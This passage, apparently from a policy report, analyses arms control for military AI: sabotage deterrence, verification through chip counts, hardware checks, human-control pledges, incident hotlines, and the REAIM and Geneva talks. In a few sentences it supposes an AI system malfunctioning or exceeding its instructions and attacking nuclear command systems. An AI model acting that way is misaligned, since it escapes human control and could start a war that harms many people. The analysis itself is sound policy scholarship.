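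Even if an attack would work, the threat of it might not be believable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. They add that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps, so there may never be a clear moment to act. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that AI projects could later become resistant to covert sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of open attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

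Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation because sabotage is preemptive. A state acts before its rival succeeds, so it needs neither a surviving second-strike force nor proof of who attacked whom. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise red line. No country has taken down the American power grid, although Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. If a rival pressed on, they say, early and limited sabotage would still slow it down and show that the threat was serious.

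Proponents of deterrence by sabotage answer the objection about red lines well, but their answer on preemption is weaker. Sabotage can work without retaliation, but nuclear deterrence was stable partly because each side could safely wait, and preemption rewards the side that acts early. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a moment that neither can define.

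Much of this disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. Mazarr expects many small and uneven advances, none of which would give one side complete dominance. He therefore wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over racing or restricting the pace of progress. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable.

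In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for each step of the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He adds that even then, the standoff would last only if each side could verify the other's compliance.

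### Answering in kind

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI carefully into command and control, and they do not propose limits on military adoption. They reserve sabotage for attempts to dominate everyone else. Threatening sabotage would also be a poor way to enforce adoption limits. A large AI development project depends on a few enormous data centres, while a military that has adopted AI may run it in thousands of vehicles and headquarters. Disabling those systems would mean attacking the armed forces themselves, the kind of first strike that an agreement should make less likely.

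For most adoption limits, the natural response to cheating is to stop observing the limit too. This does not require an attack, and a state can match its response to the violation, fielding 500 extra drones if its rival has fielded 500. The threat is also believable in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because once one side adopts, the other does better by adopting too.

A threat to answer cheating by adopting the same technology is not believable where adoption would mainly hurt the state that retaliates. If a weaker nuclear power automated its warning system, the United States would gain nothing by automating its own and would add a second source of accidental war. In a game of chicken, too, a state would rather give way than carry out the threat. Rivals in these situations would have to threaten something else, such as trade restrictions or ending a different limit that the cheater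 values.

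## Can compliance be checked without exposing military secrets?

A state cannot retaliate against cheating that it has not noticed. Satellites and spies can detect some cheating from outside. To detect the rest, each state has to let in its rival's inspectors, and inspectors who could find a hidden weapon would usually see other secrets too. An agreement can therefore fail even when both states want it and neither plans to cheat.

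Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. Military spending took about 2.2 percent of the world's output in 2016, and rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely remove that fear by letting their rivals inspect whatever they like.

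### How good does detection have to be?

In their model, state A watches while state B decides whether to arm. In each period the two divide disputed issues worth 1 in total. B can pay for a secret attempt to arm, which may take several periods to succeed. Success becomes public at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, and the model treats all of these as one costly conflict. Under a deal, A gives B better terms as long as A sees no sign of arming.

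A deal without inspections is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **δ** is again the discount factor, now for one period instead of one year.
- **λ** is the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- **τ** is the probability that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the surplus, the amount the two states together save by keeping the deal instead of falling back on punishment.
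- **k** is what one period's attempt costs B.
- **W** is what conflict is worth to B once it has armed.
- **V** is what B gets if A catches and punishes it.

The left side is what B stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat. A can offer B at most S for complying, because if it offered more, A would do better without the deal. B loses that reward if its arming succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A detects the attempt.

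Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, k is 0.1 and W − V is 6. If λ is 0.1, the right side is 0.44 and the left side is 0.18 + 1.62τ, so A needs about a 16 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If λ is 0.3, the right side rises to 1.52 and the left side becomes 0.54 + 1.26τ, so A needs about a 78 percent chance. The other values are invented and held fixed for illustration, but in a real rivalry faster arming might change them too.

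With these numbers, no detection rate is high enough once λ passes 35 percent, because B would too often finish before A could react. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short and that B can achieve little in any one of them. That is reasonable for warships, which take years to build, but less so for a drone with a tested autonomous mode that its owner has promised not to use. The owner could switch the mode on in an afternoon, which might leave the other side only hours to respond.

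The assumption that success becomes public is also more realistic for a new missile than for a software change. A state might prefer to hide a software change until a war, in which case A would need a higher τ than the formula gives. Coe and Vaynman point out that limits leaving both sides well armed need less monitoring than bans, because a few extra weapons would change the balance less.

### How much can inspectors safely see?

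If A cannot see enough from outside, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, some level of access always makes a deal possible. But inspectors may also learn where B is weak, which makes conflict more attractive to A.

A deal with inspections must therefore also give A at least as much as A could get by attacking with its new knowledge, and B at least as much as B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. This is possible only if the two amounts together are no more than there is to share.

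In the example, the disputed issues are worth 10 over time. Suppose that conflict without inspections would be worth 7 to A and 1 to B, and that B's payoff would rise to 7 if it armed. By Coe and Vaynman's formula, inspections can raise A's payoff from conflict to at most about 8.5 when λ is 0.1, but only to about 7.3 when λ is 0.3. So when B can arm quickly, A needs much better detection, and B can safely reveal only about a fifth as much.

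### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries, including the one between the United States and Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but also for protecting Saddam from assassination and coups. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the state has other reasons to fear them.

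Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 therefore did not need inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could work, since Allied supervisors had managed to monitor this kind of production in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to be inspected because inspections would have shown how few supplies it had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

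During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded in 1972, when satellites could count missile silos. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles that the superpowers discussed in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Inspectors also had a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

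The British documents are the most persuasive evidence, because officials wrote privately that they feared what inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman also say that arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the trade-off arose in very large rivalries, but not that it decided every outcome. Evangelista found that the United States did not want the agreement under discussion in 1955, and better inspections would not have changed that.

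Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, give more weight to political conditions. They examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, whereas Coe and Vaynman think good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The count of treaties without oversight does not settle this disagreement, because it may include both treaties that satellites can check and treaties that nobody intended to check.

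Governments also have to decide what detection rate is good enough, and they do this by political judgement rather than calculation. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government had decided how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

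### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Daley also draws on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on factors such as size, production methods and how fast an owner can convert the technology from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, they will learn more about the rest of the armed forces and the economy when they do.

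Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements met few obstacles. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970. Almost no agreements. |

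They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance. Satellites moved into this corner as they took on more uses. In the late 1970s the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless.

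The classification fits the record well, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and the dead zone contains only five cases. Two changes probably contributed to the missile agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the Soviet Union had begun to put its missiles in silos, so its missile sites no longer looked like the launch pads of its space programme.

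In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because any sign of military use would be buried in the code, and because AI would be part of so many other systems that states would refuse to show it. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They left out anything that only improves other weapons. The forecast is also about AI as a whole, while an agreement would cover particular uses.

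The table below applies their variables to some of those uses. The placements are judgements.

| Possible limit | Could outsiders recognise a violation? | What else might inspectors learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Number or location of large autonomous boats | Often, if the limit covers all uncrewed boats | Some naval secrets, though satellites could do much of the work |
| Number of small armed drones | Rarely, because civilian models are similar | How much the country could produce in a war |
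| AI in cyber attacks | Hardly ever | Weak points in many networks |
| AI in target selection | Hardly ever | Intelligence sources and war plans |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Hardly ever | How to disrupt the command of the arsenal |

Outsiders could check a limit on the boats by looking at hulls, as with the warships of the 1920s, provided that the limit ignores software. If it covered only boats that can attack without human approval, they couldn't check it this way, because those boats look the same from outside as the others. Cyber tools, small drones and target selection are in the dead zone.

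Nuclear command does not fit the grid well because the value of the nearby secrets matters more than how widespread the technology is. It is a narrow use at few sites, which should make inspections tolerable, as it did for civilian nuclear plants. But an inspector in a command centre might learn how to stop a country from retaliating, whereas one in a fuel plant learns little about its armed forces.

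Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in the dead zone, states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, since they can often observe what a weapon did even if they cannot inspect it. But they can then respond only after the damage is done.

### What chip counts can check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because a data centre that trains an advanced model is large and uses a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could match each chip to a unique identifier, count the chips, and compare the power they should draw with the power the building actually draws, since a gap would suggest undeclared chips.

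Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

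They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Whistleblowers and interviews need less preparation, but they work only if enough people know about a violation and some of them are likely to reveal it.

Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. This covers training leading models and deploying them widely, but much military use would be smaller. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and inspectors can measure its power use to within 1 percent, about 1,000 chips could go unnoticed. A state would struggle to train a leading model on so few, but it could probably run an existing one for a targeting staff. Baker and colleagues list a limit on advanced models specialised for military purposes, perhaps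 through rules on training with weapons data, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a similar gap. It would restrict the connections between chips so that inspectors could tell prohibited training from permitted inference (running a finished model). An army that uses AI to choose targets is doing inference, so the check would not flag it. Such a treaty would therefore do little to verify limits on military adoption, though it was written to address superintelligence instead.

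Newer work has mostly refined the checks on development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that some methods of proving what a chip has trained still need research and development.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats how a chip is used as a separate question from where it is and who has it. Trusted servers can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply. To check its use, officials could compare the owner's declared use with its line of business. That might expose a shipping company that was secretly working on missiles. It would reveal very little about how an army uses its chips, because an army's ordinary work includes both payroll and targeting.

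*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of all data entering or leaving a group of chips. This could give inspectors evidence of how the chips were used, but someone would still have to check it against the rules. In a military data centre, the underlying data would include intelligence reports and target lists.

Daley warns that even narrow reports can reveal a lot once AI combines them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better software. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check that monitors collected and kept only what they needed to judge compliance. He acknowledges that it is still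 conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs. The problem would be worse for military use, where the sensitive information and the evidence of compliance are often the same data.

### Checks inside the weapon

Inspectors could also examine a weapon directly. CSET's *AI Verification*, a Georgetown University report, proposes that they look only at the parts of a drone that control the use of force. If no AI can operate those parts, the drone complies, and its owner can keep the navigation software and sensors secret. The inspectors could then take a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. A device attached to the drone might also detect unauthorised changes from the faint radiation the drone's electronics give off. CSET says these methods need more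 research to establish whether they are practical.

This comes closest to the missile sensors of 1987, because it is meant to answer one question and reveal nothing else. It suits a ban on AI control of weapons better than a rule that lets AI propose a target but requires a human to approve it. Under that rule, AI has a legitimate connection to the firing system, and inspectors would have to understand what passes through that connection.

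Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building the compliance check into the chip. A small additional processor in a tamper-proof case would record or restrict what the main chip does. If two rival blocs did not trust each other's processors, each could supply one, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. States might use this to prove that their drones require a human decision before an attack.

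Inspectors would have to check the processors for tampering. If they test one device in 1,000 and the tests always detect tampering, a state that uses 1,000 compromised devices has a 63 percent chance of getting caught, while a state that needs only 10 has a 1 percent chance. Random tests therefore protect better against a large secret force than against a few special weapons.

Aarne and Petrie call the military version of their idea "quite speculative" and leave two hard problems open. The first is turning a treaty commitment into a rule that a processor can check. The second is preventing the drone's owner from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war begins, in a way that a rival can confirm without learning too much about the rest of the drone. A processor that only keeps records has a further weakness, since its owner can stop reporting at any time. Aarne and Petrie think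 such an arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no AI equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers cannot yet examine a model and prove, to a standard all experts would accept, that it will not behave dangerously. As a partial substitute, the paper suggests limiting computing power only for military systems, which would spare civilian industry. It hypothesizes that computing power predicts danger more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, but does not test this. Even if the hypothesis is right, inspectors would need to know which computers were military, and a state could run its targeting software in a commercial data centre.

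### Can anyone check human control?

A promise to keep humans in control is harder to verify than a limit on chips or boats, partly because states have not agreed what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* adds that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

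Better definitions would help only up to a point. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by Israel's Lavender system, and they were humans in the loop. An inspector could confirm that a system has an approval button and that someone pressed it, but would find it much harder to confirm that the person had the time and information to refuse, or would have felt free to.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) argues that secure records could help prove that a human controlled an attack by an armed uncrewed vehicle. Investigators could use these records to examine a suspicious attack afterwards and would not need access to every drone in advance. In the earlier *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann combine technical evidence with routine inspections of factories and bases, and expect national intelligence to notice any violation large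 enough to matter strategically. That expectation now seems too optimistic. Intelligence agencies might notice a large fleet of drones, but a software update could make the whole fleet autonomous without changing anything the agencies can see.

Records also work better for drones than for nuclear weapons. Drones attack often, so investigators would have many cases to compare. With nuclear weapons, they might have no attack records to examine until a weapon had been launched. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes talks on technical "firebreaks", automated barriers that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Engineers could specify and test a firebreak, but to verify one in a rival's system, inspectors would need access to some of the rival's best-guarded equipment.

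A pledge may hold without inspections if breaking it brings no advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's condition, the right side is negative if W − V is zero or negative, so a deal is possible even when τ is zero. Nuclear powers with a secure second strike are probably in this position. A weaker nuclear power may not be, so its rivals would have more reason to ask for proof that it is complying. It would also have more reason to refuse inspections, since inspectors might learn how to carry out the first strike it fears.

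## What have states agreed on military AI, and which limits could hold?

Even when inspections would reveal too much, states can agree on how they use a weapon, and they have tried to for more than a century, with widely varying results. CNAS compares cases from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, looking at how much states wanted each limit and how easily they could keep it. States want a limit most when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They find it easiest to keep when the rule is clear, armies can obey it in battle, rivals can see whether they do, and only a few states have to take part.

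### Lasers, gas, submarines and bombers

States have kept the ban on permanently blinding lasers, partly because their armies give up little by following it. Soldiers may still use "dazzlers", lasers that temporarily blind an enemy and have much the same effect in a fight. CNAS admits that it is not obvious why blinding someone is worse than killing them, but the rule is narrow and easy to understand.

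Poison gas is a better test because it is useful in battle. Even the threat of gas forces troops into masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and aim. Most states have still refrained from using it, and fear of retaliation in kind seems to explain this better than the law does. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 ban would no longer bind them if another state broke it. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Bashar al-Assad, who did not have to fear such retaliation, used it against Syrians.

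The same fear protected British cities for a time. Hitler held back from bombing them at the start of the war because he expected Britain to bomb German cities in return. Then German aircraft hit central London by mistake one night, Britain retaliated, and the restraint collapsed. This was close to a grim trigger, under which a single error ends an agreement.

Rules for submarine warfare failed because they were dangerous to follow. They let a submarine sink a merchant ship only under certain conditions, such as getting the crew to safety first. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its main protection, being hidden underwater, so navies abandoned the rules once they had seen the danger in wartime.

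CNAS concludes that states comply with outright bans better than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules and often worked, but only two parties had to agree on them, and they applied in peacetime. Whether a limit was legally binding made little or no difference to compliance.

By this reasoning, a rule that a person must approve each drone strike looks weak. Like the submarine rules, it leaves the weapon in service and relies on crews to follow a procedure that may put them at a disadvantage. If an enemy jams the radio link, no one can approve the strike, and the crew must either waste the drone or let it attack without approval. A rule that no machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon is more like "no gas" because it forbids one act without exception. "No AI" would be just as short,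 but states would never agree on which software it covered.

States may find it easier to give up a weapon before their forces depend on it, but they also know less then about what they are banning. The 1899 Hague Conference banned shells filled with gas but not gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. CNAS therefore advises negotiators to describe what a new weapon is meant to do and leave out technical details. A limit on military AI that named a model size or a training method would probably go out of date in the same way.

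### Limits that ask for little

A limit can also last because it changes almost nothing. By the 1990s some scholars had concluded that enforcement mattered little, because states usually obey treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign and may choose ones that require little change. They compare this with a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

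They call the missing variable depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them together. Deeper cuts are worth more to both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

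Many arms treaties look shallow by this standard. The first SALT agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish the ones they had started. The second SALT agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The START treaty at the end of the Cold War went deeper and cut warheads by 40 percent. But the Soviet system was collapsing by then, so it is hard to say what Moscow would have built without the treaty. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues regard as the most ambitious, also had the most violations.

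A treaty's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without it. Depth can also change while the wording stays the same. A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons requires almost nothing of governments as long as none of them wants to let a machine decide whether to use them. If software became much better than officers at judging a warning within minutes, the same pledge would require a real sacrifice, and states might keep it only under threat of punishment.

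### Rivals who want an advantage

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former US defence official, attributes the trouble with arms control to the rivals' goals. He argues that Americans treat arms control as a way to keep the world stable, while China and Russia want to replace the US-led order. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, for example, but has no reason to.

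Trachtenberg's main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. American officials hoped that if the Soviet Union was sure it could retaliate, it would see no need for a large offensive force. Instead, the biggest Soviet build-up of weapons for attacking the American arsenal came after the treaty. The build-up is good evidence that the two sides understood stability differently, but weaker evidence that limits fail, because the treaty restricted defences rather than offensive weapons and lasted 30 years despite a Soviet radar that violated it.

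In game-theoretic terms, Trachtenberg believes that the United States is in a deadlock with both rivals. However, states that each want an advantage can still sign the same agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that successful agreements have usually served more than one of these aims, and that supporters can expect their benefits at different times. In Washington, supporters of each aim backed the ABM Treaty.

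Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that bad relations and past cheating have not ruled out new agreements. The superpowers negotiated the 1987 missile treaty while relations were tense and the United States was still complaining of earlier Soviet violations, which the two sides dealt with only in 1989. Egel and Vaynman think states can negotiate without first trusting each other, but each must believe that the other sees some benefit in a deal.

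Trachtenberg also calls the United States a status quo power, but Beijing may not see it that way. A Chinese official who read Hegseth's "speed wins" memorandum could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted an advantage too. If both countries want one, Trachtenberg's argument is strong against a limit on weapons that might decide a war over Taiwan. It is much weaker against rules for preventing accidents, because a state that hopes to lead the world would lose as much as anyone in an unintended nuclear war. Trachtenberg favours regular communication between the rivals, though he doubts it will bring them closer together.

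### What Washington and Beijing have said

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a one-sentence statement on AI and nuclear weapons. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). An official Chinese summary echoed the statement, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

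The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the advice behind it. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The American text does not specify what that would rule out, and the leaders did not arrange any checks.

Two members of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019 made more detailed proposals in September 2026. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or its most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from independently attacking nuclear command systems or deciding to use nuclear weapons. He would also protect energy, finance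 and health care.

Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that neither can use the phrase to justify more automation than the other expects. Both authors worry that a machine could malfunction or exceed its instructions. The country it attacked might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Sisson's rule would still allow an attack on nuclear command if a person ordered it, so it would remove one cause of accidents without making either arsenal safer from a deliberate first strike. It could also make an accident harder to explain, because once both sides have promised that only people will start such attacks, the victim has more reason to treat any attack as deliberate.

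### Would anyone answer the hotline?

Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, through which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But a real attacker might say the same thing. Suppose the United States thinks a Chinese intrusion is 80 percent likely to be an accident. Suppose also that China always calls if it is an accident, and makes a false call half the time if it is not. A call should then raise the American estimate only to about 89 percent (0.8/0.9).

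The call would be more convincing if China also stopped the operation and revealed how to remove the software. If a real attacker would take these steps only one time in ten, the estimated chance that the call is truthful rises to 98 percent (0.8/0.82). An incident channel would therefore work better if the two sides agreed in advance on what a government should both say and do after losing control of a system.

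Silence is a greater danger, because in the example an accident always leads to a call, so the United States would take silence as proof of an attack. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A hotline could make a crisis worse if one side expects a call within minutes and the other may not make one for days. The governments could reduce this problem by letting duty officers send a few standard messages without asking their leaders.

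Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them. After Trump and Xi met later that month, the United States announced a government dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This resembles Jiang's idea, but ensuring that someone with authority will answer the channel is harder than announcing it.

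The newest understanding, between the US and China, is also the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met again in China in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

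These promises differ, because an officer who approves a machine's target after a 20-second glance is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Bessent's version covers all military decisions, far more than the Lima sentence does, but it has no text, so each side is free to decide what it has promised. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless states define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to decide which decisions to list.

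### The summit in A Coruña

Other governments have tried to put more commitments in writing. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan but none of the other six nuclear-armed states.

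In *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), signatories invite states and companies to test systems for their intended uses, train operators, keep records and report incidents. They say AI that helps with decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but that the right degree of human involvement depends on the context, the function and the risks. Confidence-building measures are voluntary and include exchanging information about national policies and how states assess risks, visiting facilities where security allows, and "considering" arrangements for crisis communication.

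Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

His description fits a cap on autonomous weapons better than the document he was discussing. A state that tests its systems and trains their users is mostly protecting itself. Signing a voluntary text leaves a government free to ignore it, so a state that intended to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma would have had little reason to refuse to sign.

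Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes the Chinese analyst Jin, who also describes a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in which states fear that adversaries will break rules nobody can verify. But Jin's other reason for China declining to join is that it is catching up in military AI and needs freedom to develop and deploy it. A government that thinks this way might reject even a limit it could verify perfectly, which would make the game a deadlock.

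Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both powers seem increasingly detached from these summits, "at least for the moment". The document can still help the states that signed it, because if several allies adopt similar testing rules, they can more easily trust one another's equipment. But with both powers absent, the summits have so far done little about the rivalry that worries Brekelmans.

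### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The United Nations talks in Geneva include the major powers, and they move slowly partly for that reason. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but had not decided whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed moving to formal negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of the year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots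 counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The proposal failed, and on 21 November the parties agreed instead to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed the push for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

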